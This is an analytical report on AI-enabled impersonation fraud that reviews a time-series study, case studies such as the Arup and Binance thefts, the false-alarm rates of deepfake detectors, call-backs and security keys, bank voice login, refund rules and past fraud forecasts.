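Luu and Samuel (2025), in *Exposing the Impact of GenAI for Cybercrime*, tried to link generative AI to crime more directly. They used an interrupted time series, a method that fits a straight line to the data before an event and checks whether the level or the slope changes afterwards. For each week, the model is

reports = β₀ + β₁ × time + β₂ × after + β₃ × time since the event

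where "after" is 0 before 30 November 2022 and 1 from then on. β₁ is the earlier trend, β₂ is the sudden jump and β₃ is the change in the weekly trend.

Luu and Samuel applied it to data from two websites. AbuseIPDB collects reports of internet addresses that seem to be the source of hacking, spam and similar activity. Its data contained 464 million reports from January 2022 to October 2023. Chainabuse collects reports of cryptocurrency scams, and its data ran from January 2021 to October 2023.

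| | AbuseIPDB | Chainabuse |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly reports just before the release, on the fitted line | about 4.6 million | about 950 |
| Jump at the release | 1.12 million (24%) | 722 (76%) |
| Weekly change before the release | +14,110 | +4 |
| Weekly change after the release | −2,560 | +14 |

The jumps are statistically significant for both sites. Luu and Samuel conclude that the release is associated with more cybercrime, but warn that the method can't establish that the release caused the increase.

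The results are weaker than they look because the jump at AbuseIPDB was probably mostly temporary. The excess over the old trend jumped once by 1.12 million, then shrank by an estimated 16,670 each week, so about 70% of the jump had disappeared after the 47 weeks in the data. Luu and Samuel call this decline trivial because 16,670 is small next to 1.12 million, but they are comparing a weekly change with a one-time jump. The decline is statistically uncertain, so a lasting rise is still possible.

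Luu and Samuel then repeated the analysis with a model in which each week's figure can depend on the previous week's. For Chainabuse, they also controlled for the price of bitcoin. Both jumps remained statistically significant, but the Chainabuse jump was much less certain, with a plausible range of 58 to 1,342 reports a week. The faster growth afterwards was no longer significant.

Problems with the data could also explain the break. Chainabuse did not exist for the first 16 months of the series. Circle (2022), a cryptocurrency company that supported the site, announced it in May 2022, and RTTNews' *TRM Labs Partners Crypto Industry To Launch Scam Reporting Platform* mentions only hundreds of reports at the launch. Yet the fitted line implies about 49,000 reports from before that date. They probably came from an older site, Bitcoinabuse.com. One day after Luu and Samuel's data end, TRM Labs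 (2023), the company behind Chainabuse, announced that it had bought the older site and combined all the earlier reports. The number of reports may therefore have risen because a young website was gaining users on top of an older one's records, even if scammers did nothing new.

The totals don't match either. The fitted lines imply about 163,000 Chainabuse reports over the whole period, but Luu and Samuel say they analysed 281,115. A model of this kind reproduces the total of the data it was fitted to, so the weekly figures must leave out many reports, and Luu and Samuel don't explain which.

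The AbuseIPDB data include only one December, which begins the day after the ChatGPT release, so the model can't separate the effect of AI from any increase that happens every Christmas. The site also gets reports from automated security systems, so a few large new users could raise the count. And the count is only loosely related to imitation, because an internet address can be listed for trying passwords on a server or copying web pages in bulk, neither of which requires a convincing message.

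The effect is also unlikely to have appeared as a sudden jump, because criminals would have needed time to discover ChatGPT and learn to use it, and the first version only produced text. Luu and Samuel tested no other dates, so a change in September or January might have fitted just as well. They also had no comparison series that AI could not have affected.

In 2023, growth in losses reported to the FBI slowed to 21%, from 49% in 2022, and UK fraud losses fell by 4%. If scams had really jumped by three-quarters in December 2022, the increase should have been visible in these figures.

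## What individual cases show about why impersonation succeeds or fails

In January 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, sent criminals HK$200 million (about $25 million) after a video call with what looked like the firm's finance chief and several colleagues. Individual cases can sometimes show why somebody approved a particular payment, which national loss totals can't. The table compares the Arup fraud with seven other cases. The rows on fake executives and lawyers and on the telecoms payroll are based on prosecutors' allegations.

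| Case | What offenders imitated | How good it had to be | What else they needed | What stopped it or let it through |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arup, 2024 | Finance chief and colleagues on video | Convincing as a recording | Follow-up messages, five bank accounts | Employee paid without ringing head office |
| US indictment, 2024–26 | Chief executives, then lawyers | Convincing in conversation | A secrecy story, a script, launderers | Employees paid; one bank's back office stopped a payment |
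| Ferrari, 2024 | Chief executive's voice | Convincing to a colleague | A secret deal as cover | A personal question |
| WPP, 2024 | Chief executive's voice and image | Convincing to a colleague | A fake WhatsApp account | Target did not comply |
| US officials, 2025 | Voices and messages | Convincing in a short message | Private phone numbers | Odd requests raised doubts |
| Arizona family, 2023 | A daughter crying | Convincing for a few seconds | Threats | A call to the father |
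| Telecoms payroll, 2020–25 | A departed employee's face | Convincing to staff in another country | Insiders who controlled the payroll | Years without a check in person |
| Binance, 2026 | An employer | Plausible to a job hunter | Malicious code, stolen credentials | Engineer ran the code |

### Recordings that could not answer questions

The Arup fraud is the best-known case of a *deepfake*, a realistic AI-made imitation of a real person's face or voice. *Combating frauds involving deepfake*, the Hong Kong government's written answer to the city's legislature in June 2024, describes how it worked. An email in the finance chief's name invited an employee to a confidential meeting. Police believe the criminals had prepared the video from public clips of the real finance chief, so nobody on the screen could respond to the employee. The fake finance chief gave instructions, ended the meeting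 on a pretext and sent further orders by instant message. Some retellings overstate the technology. ScamWatchHQ's *The Call That Wasn't Real* (2026), for example, describes copies of the colleagues generated in real time.

The employee made 15 transfers to five local accounts within a week, according to The Standard's *HKs first deepfake video conference scam involving HK200 million*. The transfers averaged about $1.7 million. The article also mentions one-to-one video calls with Hong Kong staff. If any of those calls were live, the criminals had better technology than the official account suggests.

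The imitation still mattered. Dezeen reports that the employee was suspicious at first but was reassured by people who looked and sounded like colleagues he recognised. A crude video would probably have confirmed his doubts. But a question during the meeting would have exposed even a flawless recording, and a call to head office would have shown that any of the 15 orders was fraudulent. He discovered the fraud when he eventually contacted head office.

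In May 2024 criminals used a similar video to take nearly HK$4 million (about $500,000) from a trading company. They played altered public footage of its finance chief in a meeting that lasted almost 30 minutes.

People posing as senior American officials also began with messages that gave the target little to judge them by. The FBI's *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025) describes texts and AI-generated voice messages, followed almost immediately by a request to move to an encrypted app. On the app, the impostors offered meetings with the president or seats on company boards, and asked for money, passport copies or access to the target's contacts, which they used to find their next targets.

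In spring 2025 somebody posed as Susie Wiles, President Trump's chief of staff. The impostor seemed to have the contact list from her personal phone, according to SecurityWeek's *US Government Is Investigating Messages Impersonating Trump's Chief of Staff, Susie Wiles*. Some recipients took the texts for official requests, although they did not come from her number. Others became suspicious for reasons that a better voice would not have fixed. According to The Independent, the impostor asked questions that Wiles could have answered herself and, in one case, asked for a cash transfer.

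That summer, an impostor posing as Secretary of State Marco Rubio contacted at least three foreign ministers, a senator and a governor. *State Department warns diplomats of AI impostor posing as Marco Rubio* (Lee, 2025) quotes an official who called the attempts unsuccessful and "not very sophisticated". The imitation was cheap enough to try on people unlikely to fall for it, as Herley's formula predicts when attempts cost almost nothing.

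### Questions, phone calls and a back office

In July 2024 a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages from an unfamiliar number. The sender posed as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna, and mentioned a large acquisition. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Ferrari Hit the Brakes on a Deepfake CEO*, the messages urged the executive to sign a secrecy agreement and claimed that the market regulator already knew about the deal. On the call that followed, the executive noticed a slightly mechanical intonation. When he asked for the title of a book Vigna had recommended a few days earlier, the caller hung up.

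A better voice clone would have fixed the intonation, but the caller still would not have known the title. Fortune (2024) attributes the story to unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment.

Earlier that year, criminals set up a video meeting in the name of Mark Read, who ran the advertising group WPP. TechInformed reports that they used YouTube footage and a clone of Read's voice, and typed as Read in the meeting's chat window. Typing may have let them respond where the footage and the clone couldn't. They tried to get the WPP executive on the call to set up a new business so that they could obtain money and personal details, but the attempt failed.

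The family emergency in the table comes from the June 2023 testimony of Jennifer DeStefano, an Arizona mother, to a US Senate subcommittee. She answered a call and heard what she took to be her 15-year-old daughter sobbing for help. A man then said he had kidnapped the girl and demanded $1 million, later reduced to $50,000. Another parent with DeStefano reached her husband, who was away with the daughter and found her safe. DeStefano was certain of the voice, so listening harder would not have helped. The crying would also have hidden flaws in an imitation, as in the older grandparent scam.

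Criminals try to stop the target from consulting anyone. ABC News' *3 charged in scheme to use AI to impersonate CEOs and attorneys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 US prosecutors charged three people with using AI to impersonate executives and lawyers and steal about $129 million. First a fake chief executive told an employee about a confidential deal, then a fake lawyer provided the payment details. The employee had probably never spoken to the real lawyer, so the fake one only had to sound professional.

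Brinsa, in *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money*, describes a handwritten script quoted in the indictment. If the employee asked whether anyone else had signed the secrecy agreement, the fake lawyer was to say that the boss had expected the question and that nobody else had signed yet. An employee who then asked a colleague would seem to be disobeying the boss.

An employee at a New York investment bank believed an impersonator's story and authorised a payment as part of an alleged attempt to steal about $2.85 million. The payment also had to get past the bank's back office, whose staff had not heard the story, and they stopped it.

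### Launderers and insiders

The alleged $129 million fraud also needed a way to keep the money. *A fake CEO, then a fake lawyer* (Heaton, 2026) lists losses of about $11.5 million at a British technology company, $5.2 million at a Florida pet food company, nearly $5 million at a Missouri hospital system and $4.6 million at a Massachusetts mutual fund company. Few banks would let a new customer receive and forward sums like these without asking questions.

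*Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that one suspect boasted of laundering $400 million, three times what the group allegedly stole. The suspect may have been exaggerating. If the boast is true, the suspect probably also laundered money for other criminals, which would fit Florêncio and Herley's view that laundering services are scarce. Nobody has been convicted on these charges, and lawyers for one of the accused deny them.

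Insiders can commit fraud for years without imitating anyone's face. The US Department of Justice alleges that managers at the American subsidiary of a Malaysian company concealed an employee's departure in 2020 and collected the salary until May 2025. The managers allegedly recruited an impostor when the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview, then used AI to give the impostor the departed employee's face when the department asked for a video call. The fraud had already run for almost five years by then, so AI was useful only for hiding it at the end.

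### What AI did in the Binance theft

Hackers stole $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance on 29 October 2026, in what may be the largest theft ever. The FBI blames a North Korean group, but North Korea denies it. The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) summarises Binance's report on the months before the theft.

In June an employee who worked on Binance's wallets, the systems that hold its cryptocurrency, downloaded a tool that the hackers had tampered with. Binance noticed and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned who worked on the wallets. In September a different engineer, who was looking for another job, interviewed with a company that didn't exist, met its supposed chief executive by video and downloaded malicious code. On 20 October the hackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's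 internal AI tools to take over the computers of two wallet developers. Nine days later they used one of those computers to start the theft.

The fictitious chief executive wasn't based on a real person, so the engineer had no face or voice for comparison, and an ordinary person on a webcam would have been good enough. Downloading and running unfamiliar code is also a normal part of a programming interview, so the dangerous step didn't look suspicious.

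Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the only new thing the hackers did was use the victim's own AI. He said of the other steps, "None of it required a model." His company sells software that looks for suspicious activity on Zoom calls, so he had a commercial reason to blame a deepfake, but he didn't. The hackers may still have used AI in ways that left no trace, such as writing code or messages.

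The small number of people who could reach the wallets probably limited the theft much more than the quality of the imitation did. Cashing out was easier than in a bank fraud. The hackers moved one cryptocurrency out of five wallets in four minutes and were still withdrawing others nearly four hours after the theft began. Binance froze about $2.85 billion in assets.

### What criminals say about AI, and what AI companies find

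Many criminals seem to have been slow to see a use for AI. In *Cybercriminals can't agree on GPTs* (2023), the security company Sophos examined four criminal forums. On two of them it found fewer than 100 posts about AI, compared with about 1,000 about cryptocurrency over the same period, and many contributors doubted that the tools were worth using. Skilled offenders may not discuss their methods on forums, so this is weak evidence about them, and it predates most current tools.

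OpenAI, which can see how people use its models, concluded in an October 2025 report on malicious uses that offenders were mostly adding AI to existing methods to work faster. It also estimated that people used ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as scammers used it for fraud.

Anthropic's threat intelligence report of August 2025 describes two cases in which AI seems to have done more than save time. North Korean workers used Claude to get and keep remote jobs at American technology companies, though some could not write basic code or professional English without it. A chatbot on the messaging app Telegram, with more than 10,000 users a month, offered Claude and other models for writing romance scam messages. AI seems to have made additional fraud possible in the North Korean case, because many of the workers could not have done the jobs without it. The chatbot may mostly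 have replaced existing methods, since the insiders from scam compounds told researchers that scammers were already copying and pasting from scripts.

Both companies can report only the abuse they detect on their own services, so their reports leave out criminals who run open models on private computers and scammers whose requests for polite emails look innocent. The companies also benefit from showing that they catch offenders and that their models add little to crime.

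### Which cases become public

Victims have reasons to blame a perfect fake, because being fooled by one is less embarrassing than paying $25 million without phoning to check. People can also blame AI before there is any evidence. The day after the Binance theft, and four days before the company explained it, a commentator predicted a "bloodbath of AI hacking", as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Expert warns of 'AI hacking bloodbath' following massive Binance cryptocurrency theft*. Binance's founder, Changpeng Zhao, also said in response that AI was making hacking much easier, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Binance's $6.3 Billion Hack* (2026).

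Some reported victims may invent the impostor. Asianet Newsable reports that a Binance user claimed a fake executive had taken the user's money, and that Binance concluded the user had staged the incident. Binance had an interest in that conclusion, though it could point to a transfer that started from the user's wallet.

Investigators rarely confirm that a voice was artificial. In 2020 the security company Nisos analysed a voicemail in which a technology company's chief executive seemed to ask an employee for help with an urgent deal, and found that it was synthetic, according to The Star's *Scammers now using deepfake audio to impersonate CEOs in fraud attempts* (2020). Unlike voicemails, most phone calls leave no recording to analyse. The voice in the Wiles case only "may have been" AI, and there is no public recording that could settle whether DeStefano heard a clone or a crying stranger.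 When news of the Arup fraud first broke, the security company Trend Micro qualified its discussion with the words "if true". The police later supported the deepfake account, but their investigation was still open in late 2025, according to the University of Hawaii–West Oahu's *Arup Deekfake Scam Forensic Analysis*.

Failed attempts mostly stay private. Binance counted 57 suspected North Korean threats that it stopped in 2026, and the public knows almost nothing about any of them. Segal points out that an employee who ran malicious code during a job interview has a reason to keep quiet, because reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Even the FBI was late to recognise the impersonation of officials. Its first warning, in May 2025, dated the campaign from that April, but its December warning traced it back to 2023.

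Case counts are therefore unreliable and can be too high or too low. The Hong Kong legislator who prompted the government's answer had cited a study reporting a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in a year. The police, who had kept separate figures since 2023, had recorded three cases by the end of May 2024. They also knew of 21 deepfake videos impersonating officials or celebrities, but had no reports of anyone losing money as a direct result.

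The alleged $129 million fraud suggests that official statistics can miss large cases too. The British technology company's reported loss of $11.5 million (roughly £9 million) exceeds the £5.6 million that UK Finance recorded for all frauds by people posing as chief executives in 2025, though the company may have paid in another year or through a bank that isn't a UK Finance member. The FBI's figure for business email compromise involving AI was $30 million for all of 2025. If the group stole even a third of its alleged total that year, it alone took more than the FBI recorded, which suggests that some victims didn't report the theft to the FBI or didn't mention AI when they did.

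## How well the replacement checks work

A personal question stopped the Ferrari impostor, and a phone call to head office would have stopped the Arup payments. Because such checks take time and some courage, many companies would rather keep judging voices and pictures and hope software can do it better than people.

### Detection software and its false alarms

In the Fraunhofer listening game, Müller and Choong ran a detector alongside the 2026 players, and it was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 68.7% for the players. Its weakest results were 83.7% on systems that build speech piece by piece and 84.7% on diffusion systems, which turn random noise into speech in small steps. The researchers trained the detector partly on public recordings and also tested it on public recordings, so its training data probably included speech from some of the systems in the test.

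Even so, a detector like this would mostly accuse honest callers, because almost all callers are honest. Suppose that 100 of every 100,000 calls are fake and that the detector is right 94.5% of the time on fake and genuine calls alike. It catches about 95 of the fakes, but it also flags 5.5% of the 99,900 genuine calls, or about 5,495. The share of alarms that are right is

94.5 / (94.5 + 5,494.5) ≈ 1.7%

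One fake call in 1,000 may be roughly realistic for banks. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that about one banking call in 750 was flagged as potentially fraudulent in 2024. At that rate, 2.2% of alarms would be correct. Some of the flagged callers must have used their own voices, so calls with cloned voices are probably rarer than one in 750.

Detectors make many more errors on speech from new systems. In *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on three voice-cloning programs. They report an equal error rate, the point at which the detector misses the same share of fakes as it wrongly flags of real clips, of 0.83% on new speakers cloned with those programs and 24.84% on speech from eight systems not used in training. The second test used only 326 clips, but the gap is far too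 large to be chance.

| Out of 100 fake and 99,900 genuine calls | Fakes caught | Genuine calls flagged | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong, all systems | 95 | 5,495 | 1.7% |
| Hong and colleagues, familiar systems | 99 | 829 | 10.7% |
| Hong and colleagues, unfamiliar systems | 75 | 24,815 | 0.3% |

*Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (Ho, Khushu and Raza, 2026) similarly calculates that 8.3% of interventions would be right if one interaction in 1,000 were an attack. A system that stopped 90% of attacks and interrupted 1% of honest calls would produce that figure. At the same attack rate, a detector that caught 94.5% of fakes would have to flag fewer than one genuine call in 1,000 for half its alarms to be right.

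A false alarm matters less if it only triggers another check. At 94.5% accuracy, a flagged caller is about 17 times as likely as the average caller to be fake, and the bank would have to ring back 58 honest customers for each fake it caught. At three minutes a call, that takes nearly three hours, which is worthwhile if the fake caller was about to empty a savings account, but hanging up on all 59 callers would be much harder to justify.

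Results outside the laboratory are mixed. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) cites a test in which no commercial detector reached 90% accuracy on fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. In *DetectZoo* (2026), the best speech model had an error rate of 1.20% on a collection of real-world fakes. But *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that this collection contains nothing from the latest speech systems of 2024 and 2025, which fraudsters could now use.

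Image detectors have a similar problem with genuine photographs. *LAION-Mobile* (2026) tested them on real smartphone photos. When their cut-offs were set using fakes from around 2019, several detectors wrongly flagged no more than 11% of the photos. When the cut-offs were set using current AI images, every detector flagged between 17% and 91%, and the only one below 20% did worse than chance at spotting the fakes. An online shop that relied on these detectors would reject many honest customers' photos of damaged goods.

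### Software that follows the conversation

Fraudulent calls also follow a recognisable pattern, however good the voice is. In *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on 571 Korean phone scams in which callers posed as prosecutors, and on conversations in which a real police officer issues a summons. The model classified the calls correctly 98% of the time. Commercial models without this training were correct between 67% and 90% of the time, and nearly all their mistakes were false alarms.

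The trained model still flagged roughly 2% of the genuine conversations, so if one call in 1,000 were a scam, only about 5% of the calls it flagged would be scams. It also only had to separate one kind of scam from one kind of honest call. In *Measuring and Evaluating the Performance of Generative AI Models for Scam Detection*, Topcuoglu, Akhavani and colleagues (2026) asked nine general-purpose models to label a wider mix of 2,742 messages as scam, clean or uncertain. The best got 65% right, though these models are about two years old and current ones should do better.

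Detecting a scam call helps only if the person on the phone heeds the warning. Kim and colleagues played a scam script to 98 people and asked how suspicious they were at each stage. By the end, people who got running predictions of what the caller would say next averaged 5.73 on the suspicion scale, against 4.43 for those who got no warning. People who got a single alert averaged 5.63, so most of the increase came from giving any warning. The researchers had told everyone beforehand that the caller might be a scammer, and nobody had to decide whether to pay.

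People may also ignore the software. *Anticipate, Simulate, Reason (ASR)* (Tan, See and Kok, 2025) tested AI assistance with scam messages and found that the people most at risk were often the least receptive to it.

### Marks of origin

A checker can look for a mark that shows where a file came from, instead of looking for flaws in a fake. *Content credentials* are a signed record, attached to a picture or recording, of the device or program that made it and sometimes of later edits. A *watermark* is a pattern hidden in the picture or sound itself that software from the company that added it can detect. OpenAI attaches content credentials to images made with ChatGPT, so if an employee submits one unaltered as a lunch receipt, the credentials are good evidence that the receipt is fake.

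A missing mark is much weaker evidence. Ho and colleagues note that re-encoding a file or capturing it from a screen can strip its credentials. Someone who runs an open model on a private computer need not add a mark, and most genuine photographs have none. Marks should therefore mainly catch casual offenders who don't know about the mark or don't bother to remove it. Those may be the people who have begun faking $30 receipts, so marks could still be worthwhile.

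Even a valid mark shows where content came from, not whether the person using it is honest, as Ho and colleagues also point out. A customer may use AI to brighten a dark photograph of a parcel that did arrive broken. A signed, unedited photograph might show damage that the buyer caused.

American phone networks already use a mark of origin, with discouraging results. Phone companies attach a digital statement to a call, graded by how sure they are that the caller is allowed to use the displayed number. Benda (2026), in *Testimony of Paul Benda*, told a US Senate committee on behalf of the American Bankers Association that many calls with false numbers had received one of the top two grades. The mark is reliable only if the company issuing it checks its customers. Benda described one new phone company that went from no calls to more than 136 million in a month, most of them apparently illegal.

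Governments are beginning to require marks of origin, but mainly for the benefit of people who view media online. Jakimenko (2026) complains in an opinion article, *New anti-deepfake rules ignore a key risk AI creates for banks*, that the European Union's AI Act leaves out identity verification. There seems to be no published measurement of marks of origin reducing any kind of fraud.

### Checks that ignore appearance

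A call-back has to go to a number the person already had, because criminals can fake the one on the display. In a survey that Benda cites, two large banks reported that 40% of the calls that seemed to come from their numbers were from somebody else. Benda advises people to hang up and call the number on their bank card, and families to agree on a private password. Insisting on a meeting in person can also expose an impostor. Ho and colleagues mention a Japanese case from 2026 in which a job applicant suspected of being a deepfake withdrew when the employer required them to attend in person.

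Call-backs are sensible, and individual cases support them, but nobody seems to have run an experiment on how much fraud they prevent. The effect would be hard to measure properly, because companies that call back probably take other precautions too.

The cost of a call-back is easier to estimate. Suppose a call takes $10 of staff time and one request in 1,000 is false. Checking all 1,000 costs $10,000. The average business email compromise reported to the FBI in 2025 cost the victim about $123,000, so calling back is well worth the money for a finance office. The average AI-made receipt that AppZen caught was for about $101, so calling 1,000 restaurants to catch one would cost about 100 times what it saved.

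Small claims need a check that costs almost nothing, such as software that matches each receipt to a payment on a company card. A forged receipt for a meal that never took place has no matching payment, however convincing the image. But the card record usually shows only the shop and the total, so matching won't catch an employee who bought a birthday present instead of printer ink. Employees who paid in cash or with their own cards also have to provide more paperwork or lose the money. Expense companies recommend matching, but there is no good before-and-after figure for its effect.

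When a customer makes a transfer, British banks compare the payee's name with the name on the receiving account. The largest banks introduced the check in 2020, and it probably explains some of the fall in impersonation losses since then, though banks also added warnings and delays. It helps little if the criminal has told the victim to expect an unfamiliar name or persuaded them that the warning is a glitch. Customers also see false warnings, for example when a plumber's trading name differs from the account name.

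The best measured result is for physical security keys, small devices used to prove to a website that the right person is logging in. A key works only with the genuine website, so a scammer can't use it to log in through even a perfect copy of the login page. Google said in 2018 that none of its more than 85,000 employees had lost a work account to phishing since it began requiring keys in early 2017. Google had no comparison group, but a company of that size would normally expect some losses. Biometric Update discusses passkeys, which do the same job from a phone or computer, as an option for financial firms.

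Keys protect only logins. Someone who believes a grandchild is in jail will use the key to log in and then send the money. People also lose their keys, and a company that restores access over the phone gives an opening to anyone who sounds like the customer.

### Banks and voice login

For years, many banks have let customers identify themselves by voice. The Irish bank AIB invites customers to enrol by repeating the phrase "My Voice is my Password" (*What is Voice ID?*). Voice recognition used to be an improvement on security questions, whose answers criminals could buy or guess. In 2021 US financial regulators listed it as a way to strengthen call-centre security, Biometric Update reported.

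Hong and colleagues tested cloned voices against a voice-recognition system set to accept only one in 10,000 impostors using an ordinary human voice. The system accepted clones made with three freely available programs 43%, 56% and 83% of the time. A bank's system may be better than this research model, and the clones were helped by having 20 minutes of clean speech from each person. But these rates are so far above one in 10,000 that voice alone is no longer a sensible password.

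Adding a detector helps only partly. If it missed a quarter of the clones, as it did with unfamiliar systems, and 56% of those also fooled the voice check, about 14% of all clones would pass both. This assumes that the two checks fail independently. The detector would also turn away a quarter of genuine customers.

Lichtenberg (2025), in *AI's voice mimicking software is so powerful that Sam Altman is terrified*, reports that OpenAI's chief executive told a Federal Reserve conference in July 2025 that it was "crazy" for banks to accept voiceprints and that AI had "fully defeated" them. Some suppliers were already leaving the market. Mitchell (2025), in *AWS & Google Have Left the Voice Biometrics Market, Microsoft Is Retreating*, reports that Amazon Web Services (AWS) announced in May that it would end its service, and that Google removed its own from its website two months later. An AWS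 notice set the closing date at 20 May 2026.

Deepfakes were only part of the reason these companies gave up voice login. Matt Smallman, a consultant whom Mitchell interviewed, said it was a marginal product for them and had never quite suited banks' needs. The growing risk of an embarrassing failure made it easier to drop.

Banks have mostly kept voice login and added other checks. *Banks tighten ID checks as AI deepfakes get better*, an American Banker article, reports a survey of 125 executives in the spring of 2025. A third said they had faced deepfake attacks and changed their processes, 47% were preparing for such attacks and 20% had no formal plan. Some institutions even promote voice login to customers. Truity Credit Union describes a voiceprint as "virtually impossible to fake or duplicate", which is no longer true. In March 2026 the International Telecommunication Union, a United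 Nations agency, published a standard for speaker recognition that presents the technology as a way to reduce fraud.

Dropping voice login creates problems for customers, because banks often go back to the security questions it was meant to replace. A New Zealand bank broke no rule when it blocked an older customer's online access after she failed its questions on the phone, according to the Banking Ombudsman Scheme's *Verification questions breached no duty or obligation to customer* (2026). She said that the employee was hard to understand, that anyone would have struggled with the first question and that the call made her feel like a scammer. Voice login also excludes some people. In the Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088*, a British decision about Halifax, the ombudsman accepted that voice recognition doesn't suit every customer and that the bank didn't have to tell one man why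 he couldn't use it.

### Who pays when a check fails

A bank has more reason to stop a fraud when it bears the loss. Since 7 October 2024, British payment firms have had to refund most people whom criminals trick into sending money by domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 a claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They may withhold up to £100 and may refuse customers who were grossly negligent, unless the customers were vulnerable. The rule doesn't cover card payments or transfers abroad.

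The receiving firm's half matters because, if Florêncio and Herley are right that a shortage of accounts for receiving stolen money limits much of this fraud, the firm that opened such an account is well placed to stop it. Previously, that firm had often borne little of the cost.

The rule has clearly helped victims, who got back more than four-fifths of the money it covers, according to the regulator's early figures. Its effect on the amount of fraud is unclear. Losses to tricked payments rose by 19% in 2025, the rule's first full year, but refunds encourage reporting. Refunds might also make people less careful, or tempt some to claim falsely that they were scammed, though the figures can't show how often that happens. Another change in October 2024 lets banks hold suspicious payments for up to 72 hours longer, which also delays some honest ones.

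Singapore's Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, is much narrower. It covers phishing in which a criminal uses stolen details to make a payment that the customer didn't authorise, but not payments that customers make themselves after being deceived by a cloned voice. The bank pays if it failed in specified duties, such as sending alerts. If the bank met its duties and the phone company didn't, the phone company pays. If both did, the customer bears the loss.

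Australia's Scams Prevention Framework, which became law in February 2025, puts duties on banks, phone companies and online platforms and lets victims seek compensation from firms that fail to meet them. Much of it depended on detailed rules that the government still had to write, so there is little to measure yet. Reported scam losses in Australia fell by about a quarter in 2024, before the law existed, so a later fall would not by itself show that the law works.

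American banks want the other companies involved to take more responsibility. Benda told the Senate that social media companies took nearly two weeks on average to remove posts that impersonated banks and ignored more than a fifth of removal requests. The figures come from a survey of 14 large banks by their own lobby group. Banks would gain from sharing the blame, but they see the fraud late, often after a victim has been talking to the criminal for months.

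### Bans on fake reviews and cloned voices

Since October 2024 a Federal Trade Commission rule has banned writing, buying or selling fake reviews, including AI-generated ones. A business that knowingly breaks it risks a penalty of more than $50,000 per violation. If a fake review earned a seller $20, a chance of more than one in 2,500 of paying that penalty would wipe out the expected profit. Investigators can use payments, refunds and messages to reviewers, which are much better evidence than whether a review sounds machine-written.

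A small seller overseas may still face lower odds of a penalty than that, and an honest shop has little to fear from the rule. No one has yet measured whether fake reviews have become rarer. Any estimate would also have to separate the rule's effect from that of changes in how Amazon and other platforms remove reviews.

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American phone networks, ruled in February 2024 that an existing law against unwanted robocalls also covers AI-generated voices. Finance Alliance says the ruling allows the commission and state attorneys general to act against scam calls that use them. But these scams were already illegal, so the ruling does little to deter people willing to steal, though it may discourage companies from using cloned voices for marketing.

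### Whether the checks can keep up

One reason to think the replacement checks can't keep up is that new speech systems appear every month, while retraining a detector takes months or years, as Hong and colleagues write. Offenders can also test their fakes against any detector they can buy, and even a low miss rate lets many fakes through when attempts cost cents. Criminals can imitate more than one channel, too. In the frauds that Benda describes, an advertisement leads to a text message, a call and a website, and "each channel can appear to confirm the others". Large institutions also seem vulnerable. McConvey (2026) reported in *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud* that criminals using AI impersonation took €95 million from the Italian bank Fideuram.

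*Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026) points out that an old detector may fail on a new speech generator because it relies on the wrong clues, not necessarily because the speech has become indistinguishable from a person's. In *Can Current Detectors Catch Face-to-Voice Deepfake Attacks?* (2025), detectors that had failed on a new type of artificial speech quickly learned to recognise it after further training. They often became worse at recognising other types, so retraining isn't a complete solution.

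The argument is much weaker against call-backs, security keys and card records, because better imitation doesn't help a criminal defeat them. Counterfeiters eventually learned to copy some security features on banknotes, but a criminal with a perfect clone of a finance chief's voice still can't answer the finance chief's phone. British losses to impersonation fraud also fell during the years when voice cloning became cheap. A criminal could still steal the phone number or bribe an employee, but those are old crimes that AI has made only slightly easier.

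These checks can't protect a victim who helps the criminal get past them. Benda says bank staff meet customers whom scammers have coached to lie about the reason for a payment and to distrust the employee trying to help. These customers pass every identity test because they really are the account holders. Holding a payment for a day or two may give a relative time to find out about the scam, but it will also delay someone who needs to pay a deposit on a flat that afternoon.

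## Forecasting when an abuse will grow

A bank needs a forecast of fraud to decide when to drop voice login, because dropping it years too early needlessly sends customers back to security questions, while dropping it too late leaves the bank paying for thefts. People have published forecasts of AI-enabled fraud since at least 2018, but most are hard to score because they gave no amounts or because nobody measures what they predicted.

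### Five forecasts and how they turned out

In *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) expected AI to make targeted phishing and voice impersonation much easier within about five years. In 2019, 31 people from universities, companies, police and government ranked 18 possible AI crimes at a University College London workshop, whose results appeared in 2020. In 2022 the European police agency Europol repeated an estimate that as much as 90% of online content might be synthetic by 2026. The research and advisory firm Gartner (2024) predicted that by 2026 deepfakes would lead 30% of enterprises to stop relying on face-based identity checks alone. In May 2024 the consulting firm Deloitte predicted that generative AI could push American fraud losses to $40 billion by 2027.

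| Forecast | Due | Basis | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brundage and colleagues, cheaper targeted phishing and voice impersonation | About 2023 | A workshop and reasoning about what AI does well | The tools came, some a little late; no amounts to score |
| University College London, impersonation the most worrying AI crime | Up to 15 years ahead | Rankings by 31 people | Plausible, but a ranking gives no amounts |
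| Europol, up to 90% of online content synthetic | 2026 | One executive's guess about video | About 50% of new English-language articles |
| Gartner, 30% of enterprises distrust face checks alone | 2026 | Analysts' judgement | No published measure |
| Deloitte, $40 billion in US fraud losses | 2027 | Assumed growth rates for 26 types of fraud | $20.9 billion in 2025, slightly below the path |

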